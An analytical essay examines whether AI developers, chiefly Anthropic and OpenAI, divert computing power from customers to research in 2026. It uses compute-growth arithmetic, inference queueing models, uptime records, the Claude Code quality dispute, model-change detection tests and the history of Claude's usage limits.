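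Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They found about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, with wide error bars. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A developer can postpone or shrink many of these jobs, so much of its research compute could move to customers at fairly short notice. Chips could move back just as easily when the next experiments are ready.

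Developers could switch chips from serving customers to running research agents with little trouble, because both jobs are inference. The same chips may be poor at large training runs, which need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, whereas a single chip or a small group can answer a customer's request. The biggest experiments that the agents design might therefore not run well on chips installed for customers. Anthropic's software for placing work on several kinds of chip makes it easier to switch chips between these uses.

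A developer can raise research's share of its computing power by running research at night on chips that customers leave idle. For example, a developer might split its fleet evenly between research and customers, who need all of their half during a 12-hour day but only two-fifths of it at night. If research takes the idle chips each night, it gets 65% of the fleet's chip-hours over 24 hours instead of 50%.

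Reliance on cloud partners can limit how much computing power a developer can move from customers to research, because, as Epoch AI notes, the developer may not control the chips on which a partner runs its models. Epoch AI estimated the amount affected at Anthropic from the $360 million that the company reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025 as their share of sales. That payment suggests about $1 billion of sales through the partners, which would have used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing power. If serving all customers used 40% of the total, Anthropic may have been unable to move about a quarter of that computing power to research. People who buy Claude through Amazon might then be partly protected if Anthropic moved computing power away from direct subscribers.

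### A constant trade-off or a fixed budget

Instead of making the constant trade-off Lennart Heim describes, a developer may set its research budget in advance and handle changes in demand with the compute left for customers. If research budgets are fixed for months at a time, a sudden tightening of service mid-period is almost certainly due to demand or a supply problem, whereas research could be the cause at any time if managers move chips every week.

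Developers have good reason to plan ahead, because training runs last for months and they order compute long before they use it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But such plans fix the total much more firmly than how it is divided between research and customers.

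The clearest case of a developer moving computing power between research and customers supports Heim, because OpenAI moved it to customers. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that became hugely popular for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, and ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was "forced to do a lot of unnatural things". These included borrowing compute from its research division and slowing the release of new features. The newsletter is a second-hand source, and the story supports its thesis that popular models force developers to throttle users, raise prices or take compute from training. But the account is specific, and Altman had no obvious reason to invent it.

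"Borrowing" also implies that OpenAI had allocated this compute to research and still considered it research's while customers were using it. Developers probably plan a split and then depart from it under enough pressure.

In March 2025, OpenAI was taking chips away from research while customers waited for a delayed feature. Those customers might have concluded the opposite, so the episode weakens the case for treating worse service as a sign that computing power has moved to research.

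### How service can grow while its share shrinks

If C is a developer's total compute and R is its research share, serving capacity is

S = C × (1 − R)

When total compute grows by a factor G and the research share moves from R₀ to R₁, serving capacity changes by a factor of

G × (1 − R₁) / (1 − R₀)

Total compute can realistically grow fourfold in a year. OpenAI's data centres tripled their power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and with better chips, its computing power grew roughly fourfold each year. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests another year of about fourfold growth.

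Suppose the research share rises from 50% to 80% during a year in which total compute quadruples. Customers' compute would change by a factor of 4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 1.6, so they would get 60% more than the year before, but 60% less than they would have had under the old split. Serving capacity would grow all year, even though the shift would be a very strong sign that the developer had changed its priorities.

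Serving capacity shrinks only if the research share passes 1 − (1 − R₀)/G, which here is 87.5%. A developer that starts with two-thirds of its compute in research could go to almost 92%. The limit is much lower for a quick shift, because the total has had less time to grow. For a developer that starts at 50% and whose compute grows steadily at a fourfold annual rate, the limits are:

| Time taken by the shift | Growth in total compute | Research share above which serving capacity shrinks |
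|---|---|---|
| One month | 12% | 55% |
| Three months | 41% | 65% |
| Six months | 100% | 75% |
| One year | 300% | 87.5% |

A developer that moved a tenth of its compute to research in a month would have to cut service, but it could move three times as much over a year without doing so. Real growth in compute is also uneven. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's xAI. The deal secured the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A large delivery like this can hide a diversion to research that would have been obvious a month earlier.

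Better software raises the limit further. If it halved the compute needed for each answer in the year that compute quadrupled, the research share could rise to almost 94% before customers received fewer answers.

Rising demand has the opposite effect and can outweigh all of this. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but suppose that use also grew 3.3-fold. If total compute was growing fourfold a year, it would have grown by 41% in those three months. If Anthropic had started with 60% of its compute in research and then given customers every chip it had, serving capacity would have grown about 3.5-fold, so it would have had to stop nearly all its research to keep up with demand. Growth in demand could therefore explain a shortage in that quarter even if Anthropic moved no computing power from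 customers to research.

Growth this fast probably won't continue for many years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could hardly grow faster than the whole industry. Slower growth would make a diversion much harder to hide. If total compute only doubled in a year, the same increase in research's share from 50% to 80% would leave customers with 20% less compute than before.

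## Slow responses, outages and lower quality

How long customers wait depends on the gap between a developer's capacity and demand, so the delay can be the same whether the developer moved chips to research or customers sent more requests. Outages and poor answers are even weaker evidence of a shift to research, because developers have traced many of them to software bugs, faulty releases and other companies' failures.

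### How one chip serves many customers

A request first waits in a queue until a server has room for it. The server then reads the whole prompt in one pass, a stage called prefill, and keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid recomputing them. In the next stage, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the stored results for every token. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) explains that prefill is limited mainly by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, and decode by how fast it can fetch data from memory.

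Customers experience slow responses as two delays. The time to first token covers the queue, prefill and the first decode step. The time per token determines how fast the rest of the answer appears.

Fetching a model's weights from memory to produce one token for one customer would leave most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that one fetch serves many requests. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes continuous batching as standard in the most advanced systems. With this method, the chip adds one token to each of many answers in each short step, and when one answer is complete, a waiting request can take its place at the next step.

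Every extra request makes the step a little longer. Ramani and Tantawi approximate the time for a step as

T = α + Xδ

where X is the number of requests in the batch, α is the fixed time that each step takes and δ is the time that each request adds. Suppose α is 20 milliseconds and δ is half a millisecond:

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total |
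|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 ms | 49 | 49 |
| 20 | 30 ms | 33 | 667 |
| 100 | 70 ms | 14 | 1,429 |
| 400 | 220 ms | 4.5 | 1,818 |

Increasing the batch from 20 requests to 100 more than doubles the chip's total output, but each customer's answer appears less than half as fast. A developer short of chips can therefore serve more people without refusing anyone, by letting everyone's answers slow down. The gains shrink as the batch grows, and in this example total output could not exceed 2,000 tokens a second.

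Load depends on the length of requests as well as their number. The simulator in *GAUSS* (2026) uses a similar formula with an extra term for the average length of the text behind each request, because longer conversations leave more stored results to fetch. A long new prompt also slows responses to the other customers in the batch, since the server reads it in chunks alongside their decode steps. If customers switch from short questions to long coding sessions, service can slow down even if they send no more requests.

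### Why a delay does not identify its cause

The simplest queueing formula treats the whole service as one machine:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − demand)

Capacity and demand are in requests per second, and the mean response time includes both waiting and processing. With a capacity of 100 and demand of 80, the mean is 1/20, or 0.05 seconds. If the developer moves some chips to research and capacity falls to 90, the mean doubles to 0.1 seconds. If capacity stays at 100 and demand rises to 90, the mean is also 0.1 seconds. A customer timing responses would get the same average in both cases, but the developer would know the difference because it serves 80 requests a second in the first and 90 in the second.

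The size of the slowdown also doesn't show how much capacity the developer took away. At a demand of 50, cutting capacity from 100 to 60 raises the mean response time from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds. At a demand of 95, cutting it from 100 to 96 raises the mean from 0.2 seconds to 1 second. Both cuts make responses take five times as long, although one removed 40% of capacity and the other 4%. Once demand reaches capacity, the queue grows without limit and the developer has to turn requests away, usually with an error message.

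Real services depart from the formula in several ways:

- **Bursts.** The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the variability of arrivals changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. Bursts cause queues even when average demand is well below capacity, so real delays are longer than predicted, especially on a nearly full system.
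- **Batching.** A server completes more requests per second as its batch grows, so capacity is not a fixed number. Customers may first notice slower tokens and only later a long wait for the first one.
- **Many machines.** A large service can handle thousands of requests a second, but each answer still takes seconds to write. Queueing may be a small part of the total delay until the service is almost full.
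- **Spare chips.** Developers can add servers as demand rises. In one of Ramani and Tantawi's experiments, an automatic controller did this while demand quadrupled, and it missed a speed target in only 7 of 127 control periods. Another controller, which ignored delay, missed in 27 of 128 but used up to 28% fewer copies of the model.

A more realistic model still leaves it unclear whether slower responses come from less capacity or more demand. Under light to moderate load, Ramani and Tantawi's model predicted the average time per token to within about 5% for one AI model and 8% for another, and the time to first token to within about 14% and 16%. But it needs the arrival rate and details of the server, which the operator has but a customer does not. Measuring the two delays separately would not resolve the question either, because less capacity and more demand both fill the batches and lengthen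 the queue.

### What status pages and monitors measure

Developers publish uptime, the share of time for which they count a service as available. On June 10, the status page of Anthropic (2026) put the uptime of its claude.ai website at 98.82% over the previous 90 days. By August 26, Anthropic was reporting 99.36%. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. These differences look small until they are converted into hours:

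| Service | Period | Uptime | Equivalent downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 14 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 2 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

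Claude had far more downtime than OpenAI's services, but the periods measured barely overlap, and each company decides what counts as an outage. OpenAI also warns that its figures are averages over all customers, models and types of error, so an individual customer may have had worse service.

Outside monitors may not provide independent evidence of outages. Pingoru, a company that tracks outages, takes its data from the developers' own status pages. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) lists 36 incidents in April, 44 in July, 22 in August and 9 in September. Its *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) covers all of OpenAI's products and shows no such decline, with between 22 and 40 incidents in each full month from April to September.

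An incident can also stay open for days while the service mostly works. According to Pingoru, Claude.ai had an incident open for 365 of June's 720 hours. Anthropic's uptime figure for the 90 days to August 26, a period that includes all of June, implies only about 14 hours of downtime. The hours an incident stays open are therefore a poor measure of how much service customers lost.

Claude.ai's incidents fell between July and September, while METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's development in roughly the same period. If automated research made service worse, incidents should have become more common. The expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought that quarter may have prevented some outages, and so may better engineering.

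Neither company's status page gives regular figures for speed. Slow responses appear there only when the company declares an incident, as OpenAI did on September 30, 2026, when some requests to two of its API services were slow or timed out, according to Pingoru (2026). Outsiders who want a continuous record have to time many requests of their own. A few slow answers are weak evidence because, as *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) points out, delays vary when batches mix short and long requests.

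### Overload and other kinds of failure

Few of the incidents on Claude's status page are plainly due to a lack of chips. Anthropic listed nine between November 3 and 17, 2026, and described only one as an overload, which affected two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for four minutes. In the same period, a fault at Microsoft disrupted Claude's access to customers' email and calendars for more than 24 hours, and some iPhone users could not sign in with their Apple accounts for 66 hours. Other incidents involved payments, logging in and a feature that lets Claude join meetings. Moving computing power to research would not have caused any of these other problems.

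Failures at outside suppliers can also bring down the main service. In November 2025, claude.ai had a major outage of about three hours, which Anthropic attributed to a third-party vendor, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025).

Three of the nine incidents in November 2026 involved errors on requests to Claude's models or across its main services, with no public explanation. Overload could have caused some of them. Later notices did not explain the causes either. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) announced on November 23 that the company was investigating errors on at least five models. Four days later, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced that the company had found the cause of another problem, and six minutes after that it reported a fix, but it did not say what the cause was. Anyone who counts outages as a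 sign of scarce compute therefore has to guess at many of the causes.

### The Claude quality dispute of spring 2026

A developer can also save compute by giving worse answers, and in the spring of 2026 many customers thought Anthropic was doing this. Most complaints were about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best-known was an analysis posted on the software site GitHub, which appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Laurenzo found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing code to making edits straight away. It made more mistakes, stopped too early and needed more help. Laurenzo linked this to shallower reasoning and wrote that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering.

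Anthropic had in fact reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default on March 4, when it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. The setting influences how many extra tokens Claude writes to work through a problem before it answers. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that users had complained about Claude using too many tokens and that a pop-up had told them of the change. He also thought Laurenzo had misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. This objection is reasonable, since an outsider can mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But the lower default could not account for every complaint, because Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude sloppy.

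Many people suspected a shortage of chips. Less reasoning takes less compute, and Anthropic was already having outages and had tightened usage limits at busy hours. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough compute, though OpenAI, as a competitor, had an interest in saying so. Some also wondered whether Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a larger new model, because it lacked the compute to run it widely, but Anthropic cited security concerns. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

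On April 23 the company published a detailed explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three engineering mistakes:

1. **Lower default effort, March 4 to April 7.** At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It later called this the wrong trade-off and restored the higher setting.
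2. **Lost reasoning, March 26 to April 10.** Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again at every later turn, so Claude carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
3. **Shorter answers, April 16 to April 20.** Anthropic instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

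The mistakes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. They reached different users at different times, which made them look like one general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of Claude reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug in the second change, and the bug took more than a week to find. An outsider who saw only the bad answers would probably have found the causes at least as hard to identify.

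Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, though the models themselves were not at fault. Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 model introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so this is not evidence of a decline.

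Anthropic's explanation accounts well for the symptoms, but it does not rule out a shortage of compute. Gergely points out in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that the weaker Claude Code used less compute, and that Anthropic relaxed its usage limits when it rented the Colossus 1 data centre in May. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It said it made the March 4 change because of long delays, which a shortage can make worse. Each token takes longer on a crowded server, and the delays add up over a long stretch of reasoning. With more spare chips, Anthropic could have run smaller batches and might have felt less need to cut the reasoning.

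The bug is evidence against deliberate rationing because it made requests use more compute than necessary. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their limits unexpectedly fast.

Anthropic wrote in the report that "we never intentionally degrade our models". That may be true of the models, but the company knowingly chose a default that gave slightly worse answers in its own tests. Customers who want to know whether they are getting less for their money need a broader assurance.

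If Anthropic was short of chips, as the suspicious customers believed, rising demand could have been the cause rather than research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about 80-fold, which could exhaust almost any reserve of chips. Neither Nolan nor Gergely reports any evidence that Anthropic moved chips from customers to research.

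Anthropic had been through a similar dispute the year before. In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse, and people accused the company of cutting costs. InfoQ (2025) describes the three bugs that Anthropic eventually found:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A faulty server configuration corrupted some answers from three models, starting on August 25. It affected two of them for a few days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
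- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

One of the problems had begun on August 5, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic did not announce that it had found the root causes until September 12, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). In its full report, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In both years, customers noticed a real decline but could not check that statement.

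### Tests for silent changes

Statistical tests can detect some changes to a model more reliably than users' impressions can. A test can still wrongly flag an unchanged model or miss a real change. Its power is the share of real changes it detects.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set might come from a model's published weights and the other from a company that sells access to it. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and averages this similarity S within each set and between the sets:

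D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

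*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less dependable. Its power to detect quantisation in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, a level at which the test flags changed models about as often as unchanged ones. Differences in serving software could also cause the test to flag an honest provider.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests, and a developer short of chips might do the same at busy hours. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this problem and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise them and send them to the right model.

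*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look unusual. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no swaps. In one setting, however, API-TAIL never detected a 10% swap to an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

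API-TAIL also requires the weights of the advertised model, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish for their leading models. Outsiders can only compare those models' current responses with their past ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this by sending the single letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, so the test compares averages. In controlled trials, it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, and it cost 14 cents a year.

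Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 live services, but none on the 19 from OpenAI. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not quietly swapping those models. The false-alarm rate on live services is unknown, because no provider they contacted confirmed or explained a change. The method also works only on services that reveal the probabilities. Of the services they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% did.

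A newer test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers. The researchers look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it favours. Suppose an unchanged model picks each token half the time. Three new samples will all show the same token 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³), falsely suggesting that the other has disappeared. With ten samples, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%. The researchers used five prompts with three samples each, and on live services they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found such shifts on 8 of 53 services in 23 days, and one provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model.

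None of these tests shows why a model changed. Fine-tuning, quantisation and new server software can all trigger them, and only some of those changes save compute. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can also miss compute-saving changes that don't affect the first token, such as shortening answers at busy hours. The tests would probably have missed all three of Anthropic's mistakes in the spring of 2026, because the changes were in Claude Code and related products, while the API stayed the same.

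Developers could reduce the need for such detective work by disclosing more. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one it had tested for safety. Six had terms of service restricting benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage independent tests. None disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request, so a customer would have no record of a request being sent to a cheaper system at a busy hour.

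## Usage limits, peak-hour rules and waitlists

Usage limits are easier to track than silent changes to a model because developers usually announce the limits. Anthropic changed the limits on its Claude subscriptions about a dozen times between July 2025 and November 2026. Most of the changes gave customers more usage, and a surge in demand explains the cuts better than a move of compute to research does. But Anthropic could have avoided some of the cuts by temporarily using a little of its research compute to serve customers, so its limits also reflect what it thought its subscribers were worth.

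### Kinds of limit

API customers usually have one limit on requests per minute, which stops floods of small requests, and another on tokens per minute, which stops a few huge ones. A customer limited to 1,000 requests and 2 million tokens a minute would reach the token limit after 200 requests averaging 10,000 tokens each. Developers tend to raise these limits for customers who spend more, and large customers can pay in advance for reserved capacity. Anthropic's API offers this through a priority tier, which the software blog ice-ice-bear (2026) lists alongside standard and batch tiers. Batch customers pay less and wait longer, which lets the developer run their requests at quiet times.

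Claude subscribers get one usage allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. The basic paid plan, Pro, costs about $20 a month. The Max plan costs $100 and includes five times Pro's usage in both allowances. Anthropic assigns each account a time when its weekly allowance refills, which probably keeps customers from all coming back at once.

A plan's usage allowance covers fewer messages when conversations are long or the model is large. Anthropic also tells Max subscribers that the number of messages depends on Claude's current capacity, and that the company may add other caps "to manage capacity". A subscriber may therefore get less from the same plan without any announcement.

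Microsoft's GitHub sets both session and weekly limits on its coding assistant, Copilot. In April 2026 it said that session limits prevent overload at busy times, while weekly limits control the total cost of agents that run for long periods, often several at once. Someone who runs one agent slowly all week might reach the weekly limit without ever reaching a session limit. A tighter session limit therefore suggests a shortage of computing power at particular hours, while a tighter weekly limit suggests that some customers cost too much to serve at any hour.

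If limits on existing customers don't save enough computing power, a developer can pause sign-ups or use a waitlist to admit new customers gradually.

### Why developers ration before they raise prices

When customers pay a flat fee, serving a few very heavy users can cost more than everyone else pays. In its announcement of weekly limits, Anthropic said that some customers ran Claude Code continuously and that one used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to GitHub, by April 2026 a handful of Copilot requests commonly cost more to serve than the plan's monthly price.

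An invented example shows why a developer might cap usage. A developer has 100 subscribers who each pay $20, for a total of $2,000. Ninety-five of them use $10 of compute each and the other five use $400 each, which costs the developer $2,950. Capping use at $100 per subscriber would cut that to $1,450 and affect only five people. To cover its costs without a cap, the developer would have to charge everyone $29.50. Some of the light users would probably leave, and the price would have to rise again for the rest.

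In the Scientific American interview, Lennart Heim said that AI companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everybody gets to try the product, though he expects prices to rise eventually. A limit is also easier to reverse than a price increase, since a developer can relax it as soon as new chips are running.

Some shortages result from caution about buying chips. Dario Amodei has said that nothing can protect a company that buys too much compute if demand falls short. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, he has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk. A company with this policy will sometimes have to ration service to customers even if it never automates any research.

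### Claude's limits from July 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic announced the weekly limits in July 2025 and introduced them in late August. It estimated they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the last week of December, when many customers were on holiday, Anthropic doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers.

The next change also benefited customers. From March 13 to 28, 2026, they got twice the usual five-hour allowance except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*. At the time, many people who had left ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the US military were switching to Claude, as Tom's Guide reported in *Claude usage limits have been doubled for a limited time* (2026).

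On March 26, while the promotion was still running, Anthropic introduced the peak-hour rule. Customers on the free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowance faster during the same weekday hours, but their weekly allowance stayed the same. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that about 7% of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026). Pro subscribers would be affected most. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that only about 2% of users on Anthropic's most expensive plan would notice a difference.

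Subscribers could hardly have measured the effect of this rule from their own accounts, because two other changes at about the same time could also have shrunk their allowances. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning and made some customers' allowances run out too fast also dates from March 26, and the off-peak bonus ended two days later.

That spring Anthropic also stopped some third-party tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. One was OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, which can use a model for far longer than a person typing questions. In other cases Anthropic seems to have tested its customers' reactions. Gergely describes an experiment in which Anthropic took Claude Code away from some users and then gave it back, and mentions a Pro subscriber who lost it a few days after signing up.

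Anthropic relaxed its limits on May 6, when it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists three immediate changes:

- Claude Code's five-hour limits doubled on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on Enterprise plans that charge per seat.
- The peak-hour reduction ended for Pro and Max subscribers using Claude Code.
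- API limits for the Opus models rose considerably.

A week later Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. It later extended this increase to August 31, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

The limits on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model when it came out in June, changed several times in a few weeks. Users outside the United States lost access within days of the launch because the US government had restricted exports of the model on national security grounds, not because of a shortage of computing power (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). When Fable 5 came back at the start of July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026).

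Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions on July 8 and charge for all use of it. Android Authority (2026) reports that, hours before the deadline, Anthropic extended access to July 12. The company later moved the date again, to July 19. On July 20, Fable 5 became a standard part of Max and the more expensive Team seats, still with the 50% cap. Pro subscribers had to pay for each use, though Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* gave them an initial $100 credit.

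In *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, The Decoder calculated that ordinary limits would also fall by a third, from 150% to 100% of the base level, when the 50% bonus was due to end on July 20. But Anthropic extended the bonus, so Claude Code users kept the higher weekly limit until the end of August.

The same limits rose permanently by 25% in September, according to *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026). If Anthropic measured the increase from the standard limit, a subscriber with 100 units a week in April had 150 in August and 125 from September 14. A customer who joined in June would therefore have seen the limit fall by a sixth.

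On October 30 Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) confirms that the weekly allowance stayed the same. These customers could now use all of that allowance at busy times, so Anthropic was presumably less worried about peak demand than in March.

When Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, Max and Ultra subscribers received one to three resets, depending on how long they had been paying. A reset restores the part of the weekly allowance that a customer has used on Fable models. In the example in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, someone who has used 50% of the allowance on Fable and 30% on other models goes back to 30% used. Pro subscribers got one reset and a week of Fable use within their plan. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Claude Fable models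 on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can still use only half of their weekly allowance on all Fable models combined, and Pro subscribers still pay for each use outside special offers.

### What the peak-hour rule suggests

Anthropic's peak hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, which is noon to 6 p.m. in London, so they cover the hours when offices on both sides of the Atlantic are open. Heim pointed out that customer use spikes when people are awake, while training is continuous. A limit that applies only on weekday mornings is therefore good evidence of a daily cycle in demand.

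It is weaker evidence that research had not taken chips from customers. A developer that moved chips to research for the whole day would still run short only at the busiest hours, unless it moved a great many. In this invented example, growing demand and a diversion cause the same shortage:

| Case | Chips for customers | Chips needed at peak | Chips needed at night | Shortage at peak | Shortage at night |
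|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 50 | none | none |
| Demand grows by a third | 100 | 120 | 67 | 20 | none |
| Research takes 30 chips | 70 | 90 | 50 | 20 | none |

Anthropic's use of its quiet hours is more informative. Automated researchers can work at night, so a developer that badly needed compute for them would give them the chips that customers leave idle. Anthropic offered customers twice the usual session allowance at off-peak hours for two weeks in March, and at all hours during the last week of December. It probably did not yet have enough useful work for research agents to fill every spare chip-hour. This evidence is also limited, because large training runs can't use chips that are free for only part of the day, and a promotion uses little compute if few customers take it up.

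The unchanged weekly allowance is also evidence against a diversion of computing power to research. A developer that wanted to take chips from its customers permanently would have reason to cut the weekly total. Anthropic only made the allowance harder to use at busy hours, and Shihipar advised people to move heavy background jobs to other times. Total use may still have fallen a little, because some people would not have been able to move their jobs.

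A source familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If so, Anthropic may already have been running less training on weekday mornings, leaving more computing power for customers, and the limits dealt with the shortage that remained. That would be the opposite of diverting computing power from customers to research, but it is a lot to conclude from one unnamed source.

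### What the Colossus 1 deal shows

The May announcement is the clearest evidence that Anthropic had been short of chips. Anthropic raised usage limits the same day it announced its deal with SpaceX, and Amodei told developers that the deal was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). But the deal does not show what caused the shortage. In the table above, 30 new chips for customers would end the shortage whether it came from growing demand or from research.

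The higher limits also took effect immediately, while Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Some of the new chips may already have been running, or Anthropic may have borrowed compute from research for a few weeks, knowing that more was coming.

Anthropic promised that Colossus 1 would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. Outsiders can't check whether it did, and even if it did, customers may have gained less than the data centre's full capacity. For example, a developer could assign 100 new chips to customers and move 60 of their old ones to research, which would leave customers with 40 more chips and research with 60 more.

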